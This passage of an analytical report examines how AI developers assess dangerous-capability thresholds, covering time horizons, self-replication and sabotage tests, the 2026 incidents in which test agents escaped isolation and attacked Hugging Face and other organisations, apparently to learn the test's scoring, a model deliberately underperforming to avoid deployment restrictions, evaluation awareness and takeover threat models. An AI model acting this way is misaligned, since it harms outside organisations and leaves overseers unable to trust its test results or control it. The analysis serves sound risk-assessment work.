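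Anthropic may also have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic conceded in an earlier version of its filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Experts outside the company did little better. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

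None of these figures measures harm. If the pace doubles, a developer has half as long to notice and fix each new problem, which is a good reason for an early warning. The other three risks determine whether those problems are catastrophic.

### Time horizons and the 16-hour limit

Anyone who wants to know how much a model can do unsupervised usually turns to METR's time horizons. Like AISI's cyber horizons, they measure tasks by how long skilled people need, but METR uses mostly software tasks and a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. It finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

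success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes a newer estimate that they double about every three and a half months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

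Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that experts were having difficulty measuring AI's progress. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a model completes 95 per cent of one-hour tasks and 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and the test has no tasks longer than eight hours. The curve then puts the model's horizon at about 51 hours. If the model had completed 85 per cent of the eight-hour tasks instead, the estimate would be about 158 hours. That difference of five percentage points could easily be luck, but it triples the estimate because the curve has to extend far beyond the data.

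METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks completing them. If time horizons double every three and a half months, a suite that reaches 16 hours today would need to reach about 170 hours a year later to keep up.

Even an accurate time horizon would be indirect evidence of danger, because a model with a horizon of several days could do several days' worth of useful engineering or sabotage. Short horizons used to be reassuring because a model that could not stay on task for more than ten minutes could not do much of either. Developers can no longer make that argument, and nothing as simple has replaced it.

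### Can a model copy itself?

AISI breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files and installing them on another machine. The success rate of the best models on its replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The newest models in that comparison date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

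This is good evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't mean that a model has a 60 per cent chance of escaping and surviving, because replication requires every step to work. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better, and one whose suspicious payments alerted a cloud provider might do worse. A test in a controlled environment can't measure how often a real provider would notice such payments.

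AISI's tasks also cover much less than OpenAI's definition, which extends to severe harm. A model that passed all of them would have shown it could copy itself and cover its running costs. That is worrying mainly if the model is also inclined to do so without being asked.

### Sabotage and models that recognise a test

Sabotage is the hardest of the four risks to test because it depends so much on propensity. A model that writes most of a company's code has the opportunity to plant a flaw in it, but a test of ability can't show whether it would ever do so unprompted.

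Analysts can count the people who have tried to make biological weapons, but they have no comparable population of would-be saboteurs to count among AI models. A model's tendencies also come partly from its training, which developers keep changing, so good behaviour by one version is only modest evidence of how the next will behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can examine its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, there is no fixed underlying rate of loss of control for analysts to discover.

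Developers can still count how often they see sabotage. Anthropic has committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that is clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But measuring how often rare events happen takes very many observations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for biological plots, a developer that saw no sabotage in 10,000 test sessions could conclude that the true rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, which could still mean about 300 acts of sabotage if a company then ran a million sessions.

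Even that conclusion assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only then. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and in one experimental training run at OpenAI its measured rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. This shows that awareness can increase tenfold during training, but a single experimental run doesn't establish how common the problem is in released models.

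If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the effect on the results depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model sabotages 1 task in 1,000, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.8 in 1,000, which is close enough for most purposes. But tests for sabotage tend to be unusual, with a tempting opportunity and no obvious supervisor. If the model mainly recognises those, testers may see no sabotage and conclude that it is safe.

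The measured rate may also be too low. Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they miss any awareness that doesn't appear there. Developers can help by making tests more realistic or taking them from real work, but the most realistic evidence comes from cases in which no one was testing for misbehaviour.

### The incidents of 2026

The first such case to become public was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

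The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

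Other developers soon disclosed their own incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A week later, Meta acknowledged that a recently released model had infiltrated another organisation's computer system (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). In September, an OpenAI agent in training gained access to a public chatbot (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

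| Date (2026) | Developer | Scale | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations; a harmful software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic halted external cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | About 700 agents; Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Two-week pause in some training; stricter monitoring; rewrite of the Preparedness Framework |
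| Disclosed 5 August | Meta | One outside organisation | Public disclosure |
| September | OpenAI | One agent; a public chatbot | Pause in training and testing of the most capable models |

Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring it introduced afterwards adds about 20 per cent to computing costs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new safeguards to the incident and to the growing hacking ability of Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

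### What the incidents prove

The attack on Hugging Face largely removes a reasonable objection that sceptics could make before July, that models misbehaved only in scenarios researchers had designed to make them misbehave. OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would break into another company, and it had put controls in place to stop them leaving the test.

However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems. The incidents may also have different causes. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that misconfigurations at Irregular, the testing company, could explain how models escaped. If a tester tells a model to attack a network and accidentally connects it to a real one, the model may be following its instructions when it attacks the real network. That failure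 is dangerous, but it is different from an agent bypassing controls.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same steps as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. He also argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. METR's finding that the agents focused mainly on the scoring fits this account well.

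The comparison is useful because it identifies what to watch for in later incidents. But the two missing elements are most of what would make such an attack catastrophic, and the incident provides no evidence of how likely they are to appear. Christiano estimates that the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but this is an expert's judgement, not an observed frequency.

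### Evidence on loss of control

Loss of control has the least direct evidence of the four risks, since a catastrophic case has never occurred. OpenAI's document for regulators defines it broadly, to include conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Some of that conduct could happen on a small scale without anyone permanently losing control of a model, so an incident could meet the definition and still provide little evidence about the worst outcome.

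Systematic assessment is also new. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry, and it published its first Frontier Risk Report the following May. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry on 30 November, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers can check this more directly than they can assess loss-of-control risk.

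OpenAI would set these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Perplexity also measures only ability, so it would have to be combined with evidence of how well the monitoring works.

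The incidents can't be used to calculate a reliable rate of harm. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were 58 per cent of those involved, but they were communicating with one another, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 700. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other agents ran that year without incident. Some intrusions have probably also gone unnoticed, given that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

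Suppose a developer did publish the total, and it came to one serious break-in in 10 million agent sessions. The 95 per cent interval for the true number of break-ins per 10 million sessions would run from about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold range. To turn that rate of break-ins into a rate of catastrophes, an analyst would also need to know what fraction of break-ins lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and none of the disclosed incidents came close to that scale.

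Developers could quickly improve the evidence by publishing how many agent sessions they run, how many they monitor, and how often agents try to get past their limits, including failed attempts. Failed attempts are far more common than disasters, so analysts would have something to count. Airlines have long reported near misses for the same reason.

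## What should a developer do when tests cannot settle whether a threshold is crossed?

Near-miss reports would take years to produce a reliable rate, and a developer with a finished model can't wait that long. If tests don't show whether the model has crossed a threshold, the developer can treat it as below the threshold, treat it as above, or hold it back until better evidence arrives.

Most capability tests can give a clear answer only when a model scores low. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI explains that some tests help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. As models improve and pass more of these tests, it therefore becomes harder to tell whether they have crossed a threshold. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to make decisions despite this uncertainty in all three domains.

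### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. To release a model under ASL-2, Anthropic therefore had to establish that the model was far enough below the threshold.

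Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without knowing whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers had told Anthropic that it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was still assessing whether the model could give such help and might return to ASL-2.

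In the meantime, Anthropic installed classifiers that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only on biological weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. However, it ruled out the need for ASL-4 and found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI had to rate ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and carries out tasks with software tools. The evidence that OpenAI published in its system card was mixed:

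- On virology troubleshooting, the model did no better than earlier ones.
- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's other models but not the median expert.
- On ten very hard questions that called for extensive literature searches, it answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
- Seven experts thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but also found errors that could cost a semi-experienced person months.

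OpenAI rated one of its models High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small gains could together push a model over it, even if none looked important alone. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that compares each model only with the last one might never see a gain large enough to worry about.

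Because of the rating, OpenAI added refusals, automatic flagging and expert review of suspicious requests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI soon gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

### Cyber: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI matched each skill with a benchmark and set a "canary threshold", a score used as an early warning.

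GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It did about as well as its predecessor on capture-the-flag exercises and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90 per cent against 87), but it solved 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent.

OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test, found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to two earlier models that OpenAI had kept below High, and the new model did not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular called the High rating a "conservative deployment posture", which seems right, since the model may well have been below the threshold.

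OpenAI applied the safeguards regardless. It monitored accounts for suspicious activity and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. It also redirected high-risk requests to a less capable model, as its *Cyber Safety* guide for software developers explains. A month later, OpenAI extended its High cyber protections to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

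### Cyber: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The decision on Astra began the same way but ended with a firmer finding. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification.

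OpenAI restricted its work with Astra before tests had settled whether the model crossed the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it was monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold.

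By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

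OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical, 25 days after first raising the possibility. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features.

The finding still required some judgement, because OpenAI's definition refers to exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, whereas its announcement described attacks on one browser and one operating system. But working attacks are much stronger evidence than the benchmark scores behind the February decision.

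### Autonomy: Anthropic's research threshold

Two weeks before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an older threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that it had this ability. According to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

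Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out a crossing with confidence. To avoid relying only on its own judgement, it also wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, and put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but objected that the company had relied on a staff survey when its usual methods no longer worked. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 supports his objection. In May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards to that model because it had not firmly determined whether the threshold was crossed, whereas in February 2026 it settled the question for Opus 4.6 with an admittedly subjective judgment.

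In Anthropic's defence, it took part of the precaution required for AI R&D-4 without accepting that the model had crossed that threshold. The policy required a model that crossed it to have a written case identifying its main misalignment risks and explaining how the company had dealt with them. The sabotage report covered much of this.

### Did autonomy get the same benefit of the doubt?

| Model and date | Threshold | Had the developer ruled it out? | Treated as crossed? |
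|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons help for novices | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | No | Yes |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cyber | No | Largely, then confirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, self-improvement | Yes, from two tests | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Yes, mainly from a survey | No, but Anthropic wrote a sabotage report |

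OpenAI and Anthropic resolved doubt in favour of caution in all four weapons and cyber cases, but in neither autonomy case. Six cases are too few to calculate a rate, and one of the autonomy cases involved little doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on OpenAI's two tests of research engineering, so OpenAI had good grounds to rule out a High rating. The only close autonomy case was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic decided not to classify as crossing the threshold.

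Anthropic was more cautious in November 2026, when it declared its newer research threshold met. But given METR's doubts about the models of mid-July, it would probably have done so earlier under the standard it applied to Opus 4.

The table also leaves out risks that never reach a formal decision. A week after the launch of ChatGPT agent, the blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized the abilities that trigger OpenAI's misalignment safeguards as ambiguous and said the company did not appear to measure the main one, autonomy.

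OpenAI classified some of its strictest precautions on autonomy as cyber safeguards. Because it was unsure how well Astra could hack, it monitored the model's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment. It also requires safeguards at the Critical level to cover a model that acts without a malicious user. Anyone who looks only at the autonomy thresholds will underestimate how cautious OpenAI has been.

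### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule can replace the question of whether the evidence is "definitive". Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would avert if it has. A developer that adds the safeguards pays C whether or not they turn out to be necessary. One that leaves them out can expect to lose p × L that it could have averted. The safeguards are therefore worth adding when

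p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If the safeguards cost 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the developer should add them once the probability exceeds 5 per cent. If they would avert a loss of 200, it should add them above 0.5 per cent. The cost and the loss can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

A developer that waits to apply safeguards until a model has more likely than not crossed the threshold is acting as if the safeguards would avert a loss only twice their cost. A pandemic weapon could cause far more harm than that, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary ratings in biology make sense even if the companies thought it quite unlikely that their models had crossed the threshold.

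L is the loss the safeguards would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If a disaster would cause a loss of 200 but a filter would prevent only a tenth of it, L is 20 and the probability must be above 5 per cent to justify the filter. The developer has to apply the rule to each safeguard separately, since even a high probability of sabotage wouldn't justify a filter on users' requests.

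C includes computing costs, delays and the legitimate work that the safeguards block. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but warns that some stronger protections may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Precaution is therefore easiest to justify at the lower thresholds. At the higher thresholds, both the potential loss and C are greater, and stopping may be the only safeguard available.

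A company pays most of the cost of its safeguards but would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose safeguards cost 1 and would avert a loss of 200. Society would want the company to act once the probability of that loss reaches 0.5 per cent, but a company that counts only a tenth of the loss will wait until the probability reaches 5 per cent. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the company.

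### What a test does to the probability

The rule depends on a probability, so a test is useful only if it changes that probability. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Its test gives a high score to 90 per cent of models above the threshold and 20 per cent of those below it. A high score raises the probability to about 33 per cent, and a low score reduces it to about 1.4 per cent. After a low score, a developer that requires safeguards above 5 per cent can leave them out, but one that requires them above 0.5 per cent must still add them.

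Now suppose models improve until 90 per cent of those below the threshold also get a high score. The probability then stays at 10 per cent whatever the result. The developer can still run the test and publish the score, but the result no longer helps show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its biology tests had left the level of risk unclear. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue that the risk was high either. Slower studies, including the large laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and concedes that its preset thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

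The ambiguity also undermined one of the policy's purposes. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. When it took precautions without knowing whether a model had crossed one, it protected its own models but had only a weak case for persuading others. A 5 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold may be enough for a company deciding about its own product, but a legislature asked to impose costs on a whole industry will usually want stronger evidence.

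### How many clean tests are enough?

For a question about propensity, such as whether a model ever tries to get past its restrictions, testers can repeat the test many times. If the model misbehaves on a fraction f of occasions, the probability that n independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − f)^n

The highest failure rate consistent with the tests, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of f that makes this equal to 0.05. When f is small, it is very close to 3 ÷ n, the rule of thumb used earlier for biological plots.

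A developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to exclude a rate of 1 in a million. If one test fails, excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests in total.

A large company can afford three thousand tests. At $85 each, the price of a full-length attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on one of AISI's cyber ranges, they would cost about $255,000. Making the tests independent is harder. If testers write ten scenarios and run 300 variations of each, they learn a lot about those ten scenarios but much less about how the model behaves elsewhere.

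After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that situation. But zero failures in 100 tests, for example, would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, increasing the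 number of clean tests from 3,000 to 3 million provides no further reassurance.

Apollo's finding applies to weapons thresholds as well as autonomy thresholds. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make a capable model look incapable. It can't correct for a wrong answer in the same way unless it knows the model gave that answer on purpose.

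### Precaution without an exit

Critics can fairly object that precautionary ratings are easy to impose and hard to remove. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology without definitive evidence, then carried the rating over to GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If every new model gets the same rating, the threshold no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Once the safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to pay for an expensive study of whether it needs them.

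Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate content. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might stop long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A biologist whose work is repeatedly blocked by a filter might reasonably ask what evidence would persuade the company to remove it.

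Defenders of precaution have some good replies. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies require. Anthropic argues that acting early gave it time to develop and test its protections before it needed them. It also makes sense to carry a rating over to a more capable successor, because a company that can't rule out a danger in one model usually can't rule it out in the next. And keeping a classifier is cheaper than introducing one, because much of the cost is in development.

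These replies justify starting a precaution early and keeping it while the doubt lasts, but they leave open how it should end. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it didn't specify a date or test result that would settle the question. Nine months later, it still described the evidence on biology as ambiguous.

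The decision rule applies to removing safeguards as well as adding them. A developer should remove a safeguard when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold falls below the cost of keeping the safeguard divided by the loss it still averts. To make this commitment credible, the developer could announce, along with the rating, its estimate of the probability, the study that would change that estimate most, and a date for the next review. If the study never took place, outsiders would at least know that the developer had stopped looking for an answer.

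Developers should also distinguish between concluding that a model has crossed a threshold and being unable to rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The safeguards can be the same in both cases, but governments and other companies need to know which claim the developer is making. The distinction matters most for expensive measures. A developer can keep a classifier in place for years without confirming that the model has crossed the threshold, but a pause in training is so expensive that the developer should work to resolve the doubt from the first day.

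## Can one level of acceptable harm apply to every domain?

A developer that weighs the downsides of a pause against a possible catastrophe is also deciding how much risk to accept. Even with excellent evidence in every domain, it would still have to make a value judgment about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths from a model that escapes control is as acceptable as the same chance of a thousand deaths from a biological weapon.

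### The case for one tolerance

The simplest argument for a single tolerance is that death is the same loss whatever causes it. A developer therefore needs a reason to protect people less from an engineered virus than from a model that cuts off a hospital's power, or the reverse. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* applies a similar principle to public policy, committing the government to act "proportionately and consistently" on risks to the public.

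*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a more practical argument. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, so a developer can use the same units, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a company that sets one for biology and another for autonomy may unintentionally accept far more risk in one domain than in the other. The paper also points out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, which is harder if they have already published a numerical threshold.

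A common unit also makes trade-offs easier to see. Suppose a company's safeguards leave a 1 in 1 million annual chance of a thousand deaths from biological misuse and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a thousand deaths from autonomy. If the company could eliminate the biological risk with another $10 million, it would prevent 0.001 expected deaths a year. If the same money halved the autonomy risk instead, it would prevent 0.05, or 50 times as many. A company that never writes down the two probabilities could easily spend the money on biology because it has better tests there.

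However, "equal protection" can mean that nobody faces more than a certain risk from any cause, or that a company spends its money wherever it saves the most lives. If halving the autonomy risk cost $10 billion instead of $10 million, a company that insisted on equal risk would save fewer lives than one that spent the money elsewhere. Regulators in other industries have faced this conflict for decades.

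### Limits in other industries

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines both ideas. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. An upper limit protects each individual, and HSE considers an activity above it unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE regards risks below a lower limit as insignificant. Between the two limits, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protections until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This rule directs money to where it does the most good.

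An HSE document of 1992 on nuclear power stations also defined three regions of risk, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts. HSE now considers the scheme applicable in principle to any hazard, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still builds on it. But the numbers vary. These limits come from HSE and from Koessler and colleagues' survey of other industries:

| Setting | Harm | Limit |
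|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| UK work activities | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK work activities | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
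| UK transport of dangerous substances | An event with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An event with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The upper limits are not targets. About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work in 1999/2000, roughly a twentieth of the rate HSE would have considered intolerable.

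AI needs a societal limit, which applies to events that kill many people at once, because developers can't simply copy the limits for individuals. A nuclear power station mainly endangers the people who live near it, but a pandemic or a model that escaped control could endanger everyone. If all 8 billion people faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, about 800,000 would die annually. Even the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in 1 million would mean 8,000 deaths a year.

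Regulators disagree most about societal limits. The acceptable probability of an event with 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times higher in the British row than in the Swiss row. The limit of 1 in 10,000 set by Heron's invented developer would be on the edge of what Britain considers unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, and 100,000 times the level that Switzerland considers unacceptable for tunnels. Some of the gap may come from scope, since a limit for one installation should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. The range is therefore weak evidence that society has good reasons to treat different causes of death differently.

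### One rule for events of different sizes

A single probability can't be the right limit for every event. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event that kills a thousand people means 0.1 expected deaths a year. The same chance of an event that kills a million people means 100. To be consistent, a developer would need to set a lower probability limit for the larger event.

Regulators can handle this with a formula. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the annual probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths is

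1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

Because the formula divides by the square of N, the limit falls faster than the number of deaths rises:

| Deaths | Dutch limit | Limit that would keep expected deaths constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The Dutch rule is deliberately stricter on large accidents than expected deaths alone would require. An AI developer could apply either column to every domain. The same rule would then allow a lower probability for a pandemic weapon than for a typical cyberattack.

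The developer would also have to specify what the limit covers. American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If an AI company applied a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 to every category on its list, it could raise the total risk it accepts by splitting a category. Dividing autonomy into four parts would raise the risk permitted for autonomy from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. A limit on the total avoids this problem, though the company must then decide how to divide it among the domains.

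### Do the domains differ in ways that matter?

People who want different tolerances for different domains usually cite the size of the worst case, whether the harm is reversible, the benefits lost to safeguards, or consent. Some of these are good reasons for different safeguards but not necessarily for a different tolerance, because a developer may already have counted them when it estimated the harm.

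The clearest example is the size of the worst case, which is already part of severity. A contagious agent could kill millions, while a chemical attack probably could not. A developer that used the Dutch formula and then tightened the limit again because the weapon was biological would count the same deaths twice.

Reversibility is partly a matter of severity too. If a company can restore its files from a backup a week after a cyberattack, the lasting damage is smaller, and a good estimate should include the recovery. But irreversible harm also makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer that underestimates the risk of ordinary cyberattacks can tighten its safeguards after the first bad year, whereas one that underestimates the risk of permanently losing control of a model may never get the chance. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for irreversible harm. For example,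 a developer that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 might require its estimate to come out below 1 in 100,000. The margin would protect against errors in the estimate without changing the developer's tolerance for the actual risk.

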